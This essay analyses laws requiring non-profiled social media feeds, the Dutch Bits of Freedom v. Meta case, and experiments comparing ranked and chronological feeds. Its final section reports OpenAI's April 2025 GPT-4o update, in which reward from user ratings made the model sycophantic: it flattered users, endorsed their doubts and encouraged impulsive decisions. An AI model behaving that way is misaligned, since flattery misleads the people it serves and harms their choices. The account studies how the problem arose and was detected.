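Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their interests, behavior or location. Platforms can still choose how to order content in that option, as long as they don't use profiling to do it.

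A platform can comply by showing everyone the most popular posts. TikTok did roughly this in 2023, when it let EU users turn off personalization (Gutelle, 2023). Their "For You" feed then shows videos that are popular in their area and around the world. A chronological feed would be hard to offer on TikTok, since many people follow few accounts and open the app to watch strangers.

Popularity is engagement added up over everyone, so a non-profiled feed may still push hard on the same proxy. Suppose 7,000 of a town's 10,000 residents often reply to posts and 3,000 seldom do, and the ranker's scores for the two housing posts differ between the groups:

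| Residents | Score of the report | Score of the opinion piece |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 who often reply | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 3,000 who seldom reply | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.24 |

A profiled ranker puts the opinion piece first for 7,000 people and the report first for 3,000, for an average score of 0.282. A popularity ranker uses only the averages, so it puts the opinion piece first for all 10,000 and scores 0.24. Choosing the order by coin toss would score 0.17. The popularity ranker therefore keeps five-eighths of the gain from ranking without any personal data, and it shows the opinion piece first to 3,000 more residents than the profiled ranker does. Both rankers' orderings are still as far from a coin toss as possible.

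Without profiling, a popularity ranker cannot learn that a particular child lingers on videos about dieting, so it is much less likely to show her more and more of them. That is a good reason for a law requiring a feed without profiling, but it is separate from limiting how hard the ranker optimizes.

California's definition also leaves out feeds ranked only by overall popularity. SB 976 defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or prioritizes users' posts based even partly on information associated with the user or her device, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A list of the most-liked videos in the country uses no such information. A list of videos popular nearby uses the user's location, so it would probably need the exception for information that the platform does not persistently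 associate with her.

The law also exempts posts by creators whose work the user has "expressly and unambiguously" requested, so a platform can still fill a child's feed with posts from accounts she follows. Ranking those posts by how likely she is to click on them would use her history again, but ranking them by total likes apparently would not.

### What each law adds

Two other articles of the DSA affect how easily users can choose the option that Article 38 requires. Article 27(3) requires a platform with several ranking options to let users choose an option and change it at any time, through a control that is easy to reach from where the ranking happens. Article 25 forbids interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely.

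China's rules on recommendation algorithms apply to services of any size. Under Article 17, a service must offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendation off, and it must stop recommending at once when they switch it off. It must also let users select or delete the tags it uses to describe them. Deleting a tag such as "weight loss" reduces personalization on that subject without changing the rest of the feed, though the platform may be able to infer the interest again from what the user watches next. Few other legal rights offer a setting between full personalization and none.

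New York passed its SAFE for Kids Act in 2024 but left the details to the state's attorney general, who issued the final rules in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *NY Social Media Restrictions Take Effect In January* (2026), platforms' main duties are to confirm users' ages and to stop using minors' personal data to recommend content to them. A parent can choose to allow these recommendations. The act also forbids a platform to degrade its service or raise its price because it isn't allowed to show a child the personalized feed. Without this ban, a platform could make the plain feed unattractive by removing features.

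SB 976 also lets parents lift the ban for under-18s. For now, the law binds a platform only when it actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, platforms must follow the attorney general's regulations for assessing age. Platforms must also give parents a control that limits a child's access to the addictive feed, set by default to an hour a day. Unlike Virginia's blocked limit on whole apps, this one covers only the optimized feed, so a teenager who has used up the hour can still read messages and search.

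California's AB 1709, signed on 10 September 2026, forbids platforms to provide addictive feeds or autoplay to under-16s. *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds* (Rijo, 2026) does not list parental consent among the exceptions. A platform may keep a child's account if it removes the addictive feed and autoplay, but otherwise must delete the account and its associated personal information. The maximum penalty per affected child is $25,000 for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one. Only the attorney general or a local public prosecutor can sue.

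The law relies on a separate statute, the Digital Age Assurance Act, to establish users' ages. Rijo notes that that act had not yet taken effect when Newsom signed the ban. When setting a penalty, a court must consider the platform's size, how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and whether the platform tried in good faith to comply.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom has tested how the European option works in practice. Meta offered a non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram, but users of Instagram's Android app had to go through several menus to reach it, according to EU DisinfoLab (2025). They then lost direct access to features such as private messages, and the app returned to Meta's own feed every time they opened it.

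In April 2025, Bits of Freedom and three partner organizations complained about Meta to Ireland's regulator, which supervises the company because its European headquarters are in Dublin. Their complaint (Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF (2025)) relied on Articles 25, 27(3) and 38. Bits of Freedom also asked Meta directly to respect users' choices. After talks failed, it went to the Amsterdam District Court in September. It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases, because the Netherlands was to hold a parliamentary election on 29 October.

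The court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It found that a user who moves from one part of an app to another has not decided to go back to a profiled feed. It also held that asking people to choose again at every visit causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The court treated the automatic reset as a dark pattern, a manipulative interface design of the kind Article 25 forbids (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*).

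The ruling gave Meta two weeks to carry out two orders, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) later restated:

- Facebook and Instagram had to keep a user's choice of a "chronological or otherwise non-profiling-based" system when she moved to another section or reopened the app.
- The choice had to be directly and easily accessible on the home page of Instagram's Android app, in Instagram's Reels section, and on Facebook's home page and in its Reels section.

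Each day of non-compliance would cost Meta €100,000, up to a total of €5 million. The orders covered only users in the Netherlands.

Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so the election that had made the case urgent took place with the old interface. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the original ruling, but said technical faults would delay them until mid-March for around 4% of users.

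According to Bits of Freedom (2026), Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA one working day before the appeal hearing in January. Its main remaining argument was that the matter was not urgent. On 10 March the court of appeal rejected that argument and doubled the cap on penalties to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old cap after 50 days and could then have ignored the order without further penalty. The new cap, which is less than Meta earns in an hour, would be reached after 100 days.

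The court rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that Instagram's iPhone app marks the menu of feeds only with a small downward arrow, because it thought users could understand the arrow well enough. It also declined to consider the features that users lose when they leave the profiled feed, because the group had not attached any claim to them. A platform can therefore comply with these orders and still make the alternative feed less useful.

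In May 2026 Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but does not reassess the facts. Meta also told Reuters that it would contest the ruling in full proceedings and was confident that it complied with the DSA. The Dutch government has pointed out in an answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer) that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the DSA. A DSA Observatory investigation found limited access to non-profiled feeds on Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat too, so an EU-wide ruling could affect other companies' apps and users outside the Netherlands.

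### How many people switch

No platform or regulator appears to have published a reliable count of people who use a non-profiled feed. The European Commission does not seem to know the number, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to such a feed. Fabbri ends his account of the Dutch case by asking whether people will use the control they have won.

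A count of how often people used the chronological feed before the Dutch ruling would have understated demand for it. Suppose a user always prefers that feed, but the app resets to the profiled feed on each visit and she bothers to switch only one time in five. The platform would record her in the profiled feed on 80% of visits, and a manager might conclude that she likes it. Once the app remembers her choice, she gets the chronological feed on every visit, although her preference hasn't changed.

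Meta can probably measure how much the obstacles affected use of the non-profiled feed. From January to mid-March 2026, about 96% of its Dutch users had the new interface and the rest had the old one. If the two groups were otherwise similar, Meta could compare the share of each group that used the feed. The comparison would be less reliable if the technical faults mostly affected certain phones or kinds of user.

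Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that when people switch to a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction drops sharply. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that Australian legislators regard the extra engagement as the harm, so they want it to fall. This reply does not address the drop in satisfaction, which would be a drawback even to someone who distrusts engagement. However, Mosseri's remarks do not make clear how Instagram measured satisfaction or whether the users had chosen the feed themselves.

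### Is ordering posts a form of speech?

In the United States, the future of these laws depends on the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions to remove or demote posts under its own standards as protected expression, much like a newspaper editor's choices. But the Court left open whether the same protection extends to feeds that respond only to how users behave.

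NetChoice, the trade association that also sued Virginia, challenged SB 976 on behalf of its members. On 9 September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, largely upheld the law. The court reasoned that feeds range from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' revealed preferences. Where a feed falls in that range depends on how it works, so each company would have to bring its own case. The court also found that NetChoice, in challenging the law as a whole, had not shown that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones.

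The ruling did not settle whether a personalized feed is speech. The court upheld the rule that minors' accounts must be private by default, applying intermediate scrutiny, a moderately demanding test, as JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* explains. The court blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts on posts by default.

Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, then sued separately with evidence about their own systems. They argued that each feed conveys a message, roughly "we think you will find these posts interesting." Employees write the ranking systems and decide what those systems should maximize, so in the companies' view the results express human judgment. They also argued that nobody can separate personalization from content moderation, because both determine what appears in the feed.

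Judge Edward Davila rejected these arguments on 5 August 2026 and refused to block the law. He described a personalized feed as "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that a platform that removes hate speech has judged it to be bad, but one that shows someone a series of cat videos has formed no view about cats. Nor did he think that choosing engagement as the goal counted as a message. He considered moderation separable from ranking because it mostly decides what may appear on the platform before ranking begins, and SB 976 does not restrict it. He also treated chronological order as non-expressive, relying on a concurring opinion in *Moody*.

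California and its supporters regard the feed as a product feature that a state may regulate as conduct. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children* (2025) groups algorithmic feeds with notifications and other design features that keep children on an app for hours. The privacy group EPIC (2026) calls the choice to add such features "content-agnostic", meaning that it does not depend on what the posts say.

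Davila's line between moderation and personalization is less clear in an actual ranking formula. X penalizes predicted reports and repeated posts by one author during the ranking, and these penalties look like judgments about what a good feed contains. But most of the score still comes from predictions about the individual user, and SB 976 would let X keep any adjustment that doesn't depend on that user's data.

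The distinction may also affect what platforms choose to maximize. If pure engagement ranking has the weakest claim to protection, a company can strengthen its case by building more of its own values into the feed. YouTube told the court that it optimizes for "long-term user satisfaction", though Davila treated this as another prediction of what users will like. If higher courts disagreed with him, a state might find it easier to restrict a platform that crudely maximizes engagement than one that optimizes a better proxy just as hard.

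As the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) emphasizes, teenagers have their own speech rights. Mackey (2026), writing for the EFF in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, argues that requiring a parent's permission deprives young people of a tool for finding other users' speech. Davila answered that they can still search for anything on the platform. That answer works for a teenager who wants videos about a band she already likes, but it is less convincing for one with an unusual illness who doesn't know that other patients make videos about it and might have found them through recommendations.

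The dispute, now called *Meta v. Bonta*, has gone back to the Ninth Circuit, where the EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation filed a joint brief in September 2026. For now, California may enforce the ban on addictive feeds and the one-hour default. Davila noted that his decision was preliminary and that further evidence could still show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

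### Chronological order as a baseline

A chronological feed has a large advantage over any limit on ranking strength because almost anyone can check it. An inspector can open an account, follow 20 others, write down when each posts, and confirm that every post appears, newest first. A popularity feed is harder to check because the platform has to reveal how it counts popularity, over what period and in which places.

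A good baseline has to be easy to check, reasonably harmless, and hard for other people to corrupt. Chronological order is easy to check, but it is also easy to corrupt. Mosseri complains that chronological feeds fill up with posts from "companies, brands, and publishers", and Constantin accepts that this is a real problem.

Suppose a user follows 180 friends who each post once every five days, and 20 brands and publishers that each post 12 times a day. Friends are 90% of the accounts she follows, but their 36 posts a day are only 13% of the 276 in her feed. When she reads 35 posts in a sitting, four or five come from friends. If the brands and publishers double their output, that falls to two or three, even though her preferences have not changed.

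Constantin argues that professional accounts post so much because Instagram's ranked feed rewarded them for it. That may explain how the habit began, but chronological order rewards volume even more directly, so there is little reason to expect the habit to fade once the ranking is removed.

Showing only the newest post of the day from each account would help. Friends would then supply 36 of the feed's 56 posts, or 64%. The feed would still use no profile, and an inspector could still check it with a list of post times. People who want every update, for example from a local newspaper during a flood, would miss some, so users would need a way to exempt an account.

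How much harmful content reaches a feed also depends on whose posts it includes. A feed limited to followed accounts excludes most strangers' spam because the user chooses each account. Anyone with enough automated accounts can fill a chronological feed of all public posts. Laws that require only a non-profiled feed allow both kinds.

Platforms influence even a feed of followed accounts, since most apps suggest accounts to follow. A platform could show posts in chronological order but choose its suggestions by how much engagement each account would bring. After a year, the feed would consist largely of accounts the platform had picked for engagement. In Europe, Article 38 probably covers such suggestions because it applies to every recommender system on a platform. California's definition refers to pieces of media, so it may not cover a list of suggested accounts.

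## What experiments found when ranking was switched off

Lawmakers who require an unranked feed expect it to do less harm than a ranked one. Researchers have tested this by changing the feeds of thousands of volunteers and comparing these volunteers with others whose feeds stayed the same. Most of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ. An effect of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and 0.5 SD to about the 69th.

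### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known test took place around the 2020 American presidential election. Academics led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan worked with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and recruited adult users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, they randomly assigned more than 20,000 volunteers on each platform to either the usual ranked feed or a chronological one. The results appeared in *Science* in 2023.

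Chronological feeds made people use the platforms less. The volunteers were already heavy users. The Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* reports that on Facebook, those with the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the ranked group (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Some of this time went to competitors. Over the whole study, the chronological group spent 2.2 hours (36%) more on TikTok and 5.6 hours (20%) more on YouTube, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

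The content of the feeds changed too:

| Share of the feed | Facebook, ranked | Facebook, chronological | Instagram, ranked | Instagram, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% | No decrease |

These figures are shares of what people saw, and the chronological group also spent less time looking at posts. If both groups saw posts at the same rate per minute, the chronological group on Facebook saw about a third more untrustworthy content in total than the other group, less than half as much uncivil content, and slightly less political content. Whether someone would prefer the chronological feed therefore depends on whether they worry more about insults or false news.

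After three months, the groups did not differ significantly in their positions on issues, political knowledge, turnout or affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Iyer lists some of the researchers' explanations. Three months may be too short to change attitudes, and ranking still affected the chronological group indirectly, because their friends kept ranked feeds and shared what they found there.

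Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and it had no say over the findings. Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but thought that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### Meta's emergency changes

Meta changed the ranked feed while the study was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The *Science* paper did not report these measures. The study therefore compared its chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking.

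Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency measures caused all of that fall, the ranked feed would have carried more untrustworthy content without them, and the increase from switching to chronological order would have been about 28% instead of 69%. But the fall began on 3 November, so it covers only 51 of the study's 91 days. Correcting only those days gives an increase of about 46%.

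Both corrections are rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and nobody outside Meta knows when most of the 63 measures took effect. A surge of election rumors at the same time could also have hidden part of the measures' effect. Even so, the chronological feed probably contained more untrustworthy content than the normally ranked feed, though by less than the published figure suggests.

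The dispute also shows that "the ranked feed" changes over time. Within a few weeks, Meta apparently removed much of the untrustworthy content from its feed while still ranking it. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who said the company later withdrew the safeguards to protect growth. An outsider who compares a limit with ordinary ranking needs a record of such changes, and platforms do not have to publish one.

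### What Twitter users said about the posts

Milli and colleagues measured users' immediate responses to individual posts rather than their political attitudes. In February 2023, they showed each of 806 Twitter users a mix of ten posts from the user's ranked timeline and ten from the chronological one. For each post, they asked who its author was angry at, how it made the user feel, and whether the user wanted to see more like it.

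Compared with the chronological feed, ranking selected posts whose authors sounded angrier (by 0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents (by 0.17 SD). Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The researchers found the same pattern when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labeled the posts.

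Twitter users slightly preferred ranked posts to time-ordered ones overall (by 0.06 SD), but for political posts they preferred the time-ordered ones (by 0.18 SD). This might be a reason to weaken ranking only for political posts, although Facebook's attempts to do so had mixed results.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. Each post scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not, and the feed showed the ten highest-scoring posts. This feed was less angry and hostile than Twitter's. Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on her opponents stayed about as common.

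Many posts tied because there were only three possible scores. The first version of the feed broke ties at random. A second version chose the less hostile post in each tie, and it contained far fewer hostile posts without showing people more from their own side. Once posts were good enough by the reader's own account, the feed could use a second criterion to choose among them with little loss to her. This is close to mild optimization, and it worked in a pool of only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, whereas a platform has thousands to choose from.

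This study recorded volunteers' reactions to single posts during a survey and did not change anyone's feed, so it cannot show whether the extra anger lasts beyond the survey. The volunteers were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Facebook study tested only what happens when ranking stops, because nearly all its participants had used ranked feeds for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when ranking starts. X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and 24% of the study's volunteers were already using the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 of them completed the final survey.

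| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

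Every effect of switching ranking on was statistically significant except the one in the last row. Switching ranking off had no statistically significant effects. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 33% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 41% of those who moved to the ranked feed.

The asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching ranking off undid the effect of switching it on, the combined attitudes would have moved by about −0.12 SD. The estimate was +0.02 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04, and it came from three times as many people as the estimate for switching ranking on.

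Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. X's ranking cut the share of posts from news organizations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%. People who switched ranking on began to follow more conservative activists, and people who switched it off did not unfollow accounts they already followed. Ranking therefore also changed the chronological feed, which serves as the baseline. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched ranking on contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

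Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the two groups already differed. The people who had sought out the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest and used X more often, and they may also differ in ways the survey missed. Reweighting the groups to match on age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but it cannot correct for unmeasured traits, such as a strong wish for control.

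The political direction of the shift is probably specific to X in that period. The ranking favored conservative posts, and mainly Republicans and independents changed their views. Epstein and colleagues found a related pattern in 2024, when X's ranking favored posts expressing tradition, conformity and security over posts expressing care for others. Whichever way a feed leans, ranking posts for engagement can change opinions even if nobody designed it to, and removing the ranking later may not reverse the change.

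If the account-following explanation is correct, it would also explain why the 2020 study found no change in attitudes. The right to switch off ranking would then benefit someone who has used a ranked feed for ten years less than someone opening her first account. An existing user might also need help reviewing the accounts she follows.

### What personalization is worth

Feeds can work much less well without personal data where people depend on them to find things. The experiment in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* covered 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest online retailer. For a random group of them, the researchers stopped the home page's recommendation system from using personal data. Purchases fell by 81%, and mainstream products and larger sellers got more of the exposure, according to Harvard Business Review (2024).

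The change applied to home page recommendations, and customers could still search for what they wanted, so their total purchases presumably fell by less. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about popularity ranking, which did fairly well when there were only two housing posts to rank. Alibaba's customers choose among a vast number of products, and the most popular ones are seldom what a particular shopper needs that day.

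Netflix would lose far less by switching to simpler algorithms. Smith's *Netflix Study Quantifies the True Value of Personalized Recommendations* summarizes research on the company's viewing data, which estimates that its recommender system produces 4% more engagement than an older method of personalization and 12% more than ranking by popularity. These figures are predictions from a model of viewers' choices, since Netflix did not switch its recommendations off. Netflix also has a much smaller catalogue, and people who sit down to watch something usually do.

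Both studies suggest that personalization helps producers who are not already famous. Without it, exposure at Alibaba shifted towards large sellers. At Netflix, moderately popular titles gained the most from personalization. A field experiment at Wayfair, an American online retailer, likewise found that personalized recommendations matched customers with more suitable products and benefited both sellers and the company. A rule against personalization would therefore harm small businesses that had no part in designing the ranking.

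None of these figures can be applied directly to a social media feed. A purchase is a fairly good sign that someone wanted the product, but an extra half hour of scrolling may be time the user regrets. The group given a chronological feed spent a fifth less time on Facebook, which was a loss for Meta, but the study did not establish whether the users were worse off.

Asking people what a better feed is worth to them would not reliably show how much it benefits them. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could pay to choose between two algorithms. They were willing to pay for the better one, but each extra dollar of estimated benefit raised their offers by only 15 cents on average. People who underestimate good ranking this much might turn it off and be worse off, or keep a bad feed because they do not expect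 another to be much better.

### Feeds between the extremes

Meta's 2020 project included experiments that left ranking on and changed part of the feed. In one, Facebook removed all reshared posts. Political news fell by more than half, untrustworthy content fell by 31%, and time on the platform fell by about 5%, from 73% to 64% above the average user's. People also knew less about the news afterwards. In another, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Facebook cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. A third experiment, described in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reduced untrustworthy content by about 70%. None of the three measurably changed polarization.

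The reshare experiment ran alongside the chronological one, so their results are easy to compare. Removing reshares lowered the proportion of untrustworthy content by 31%, while removing ranking altogether raised it by 69%. A partial restriction can therefore produce better results than either full ranking or no ranking.

The most relevant recent trial compared five different feeds at once. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and gave them a browser extension that altered their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. The extension took the 30 to 50 posts that the platform had put at the top and passed them to the researchers' own ranking server. Two of the five feeds only changed the order:

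- One moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.

The other three changed which posts appeared. One replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and another replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would value. The last added news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

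The five new feeds reduced affective polarization by an average of 0.027 SD. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this equals about two and a half years of growth. The feed that moved down outrage and the one that added news had the largest effects, of 0.042 and 0.044 SD. The feed that moved up constructive posts without moving down hostile ones had no significant effect, though the trial could not reliably distinguish its effect from that of the feed that did both.

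The new feeds barely changed engagement. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. The increase suggests that X's usual feed was not maximizing the time users spent, at least on desktop computers. But people with the new feeds also rated their recent experience of social media slightly worse (by 0.038 SD), mainly those who got the added news or the stereotype-challenging posts.

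Effects this small warrant caution. Stray and colleagues named ten main outcomes in advance, and only three changed significantly. The final survey drew 3,739 responses, compared with 16,823 at sign-up, although the people who left did not differ noticeably from those who stayed. An earlier experiment lends the trial some support. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile partisan posts up or down in X's feed for ten days and found a change of 2.1 points.

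The evidence is too weak to conclude that re-ranking reduces polarization but removing ranking does not. When the X experiment switched ranking off, the smallest effect it could have detected was about 0.03 SD, so a chronological feed might reduce polarization as much as re-ranking does without the experiment detecting it.

These feeds mostly changed the target, but the two that only reordered posts also weakened the platform's own optimization. Suppose a platform picks 40 posts from 2,000 by predicted engagement, and the new order is unrelated to engagement. The first post is then effectively a random draw from the top 2%, as it would be under a quantilizer with q = 0.02. The KL divergence between how the first post is chosen and a random draw from all 2,000 falls from 7.6 to 3.9 nats. However, a user who reads all 40 posts still sees the same posts the platform chose for her.

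### What two endpoints leave out

Most of these experiments compare full ranking with no ranking, so their results aren't enough to predict the effect of a limit on optimization strength, which would fall somewhere between the two. Suppose full ranking causes 10 units of harm and a chronological feed causes 2. Halving the strength could leave 6 units if harm rises steadily, perhaps 3 if most of it comes from the last, most aggressive steps, and perhaps 9 if most of it comes from the first steps.

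Benefits are even easier to miss. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, the gain in true value peaks, then falls back to zero twice as far from the start as the peak. An experiment that compared only the start with that later point would find no difference, and researchers might conclude that ranking doesn't matter. Nobody knows whether feeds follow such a curve, but finding no difference between those two points wouldn't be evidence against it.

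Switching ranking on changes more than how strongly a feed is optimized. On X, it reorders posts and also adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If people become angrier, either change could be the cause, so a limit that affects only the order might not reduce the anger.

The experiments are also limited because they change the feed for individuals while everyone around them keeps the ranked one. A newspaper that gains readers with furious headlines will not stop because 20,000 volunteers see posts in chronological order. Milli and colleagues make this criticism of the 2020 study, but it also applies to their own, because the posts in the chronological feed came from people who had already learned what Twitter's ranking rewarded. Stray and colleagues expect their re-ranked feeds to do more good if a whole platform adopts them, since writers would adapt. Writers could adapt to a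 chronological feed in harmful ways, because it rewards frequent posting.

Short duration is less of a problem for the six-month trial. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. The X experiment lasted half that long. In Meta's test of fewer notifications, visits took about a year to recover.

### An experiment that would trace the curve

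A better experiment would give several groups the same pool of posts and the same scoring formula, and vary only how strongly the feed favors high scores. With 2,000 candidates, one group could see random draws from the whole pool, four others could see random draws from the top half, quarter, tenth and 2%, and a sixth could keep the usual ranking. At the first position, these six settings correspond to 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.3, 3.9 and 7.6 nats. The platform would have to keep the formula fixed during the experiment or log every change.

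The researchers would record the platform's score alongside outcomes the platform does not maximize, such as whether people thought the next day that their time had been well spent, what they knew about current events, and how they felt about the other party. If the score kept rising across settings while the survey answers rose and then fell, the researchers could see where true value peaked and the range of settings around that peak.

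Some people in each group should have new accounts. Others should switch from strong ranking to weak, or the reverse, to test whether the harm depends on the order. To capture how writers and publishers behave, the experiment would have to assign whole towns or language communities to a setting, so that most of a local newspaper's audience had the same kind of feed.

Such an experiment would be large. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of δ standard deviations between two groups,

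people per group ≈ 16 / δ²

Detecting an effect of 0.027 SD, the average in the five-feed trial, requires about 22,000 people per group, or 130,000 for six groups. Neighboring settings would differ by less than that, so telling them apart would take more people. Assigning whole towns also raises the number, because people in the same town resemble one another. If the researchers surveyed 1,000 people in each town and differences between towns accounted for 1% of the variation in answers, they would need 11 times as many people, or about 240 towns per group.

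Platforms have enough users for this, but their routine tests usually compare two finely tuned versions of the same ranker. Outside researchers could run a smaller version with a browser extension that shuffles the top 10, 20 or 40 posts for different groups. The extension would reach only desktop users, and it could weaken the ranking only among posts the platform had already chosen.

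## Slowing changes to what a system maximizes

Platforms often change their formulas faster than anyone can study the effects. X altered its "not interested" weight four times between August and early December 2026, while Meta needed about a year to see the full effect of sending fewer notifications. A harmful formula keeps doing harm until someone notices and reverses the change, so a platform can reduce the harm by releasing a new formula to fewer people at first, even if the platform optimizes just as hard.

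### Counting exposure

A simple measure of what is at stake is

exposure = users affected × months until detection

Suppose a platform with 100 million users changes what its feed maximizes, and nobody notices for six months that the change is harmful. A full release would result in 600 million user-months of exposure, compared with 12 million for a trial on 2% of users. But a six-month trial would also delay good changes by six months for the other 98 million users.

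If harm takes equally long to notice either way, the trial is worth that price only when

chance of harm × harm per user-month > chance of benefit × benefit per user-month

If one change in ten is harmful and the rest help, delaying them all is worthwhile only if a bad change does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. Many routine updates would fall short of that threshold. But a trial has a comparison group, so it can reveal harm sooner than a full release would. If a trial took one month to reveal harm and a full release took six, the threshold would fall to about one and a half times.

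The case for a trial is also stronger when the harm from a change would continue after the change is reversed. On X, for example, turning ranking off did not seem to undo the effects of turning it on.

Small trials can miss rare harms. If a change seriously hurts one user in a million each month, a trial on 2 million people would produce about two cases a month, too few to distinguish from chance. A full release to about 100 million people would produce about 100 cases a month.

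### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

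Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of users' positive reactions.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

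ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Four days at that scale is up to 67 million user-months, more than a six-month trial on 2% of those users would have produced. The exposure was therefore large even though the problem was detected quickly. A subtler change of the same kind could have lasted much longer.

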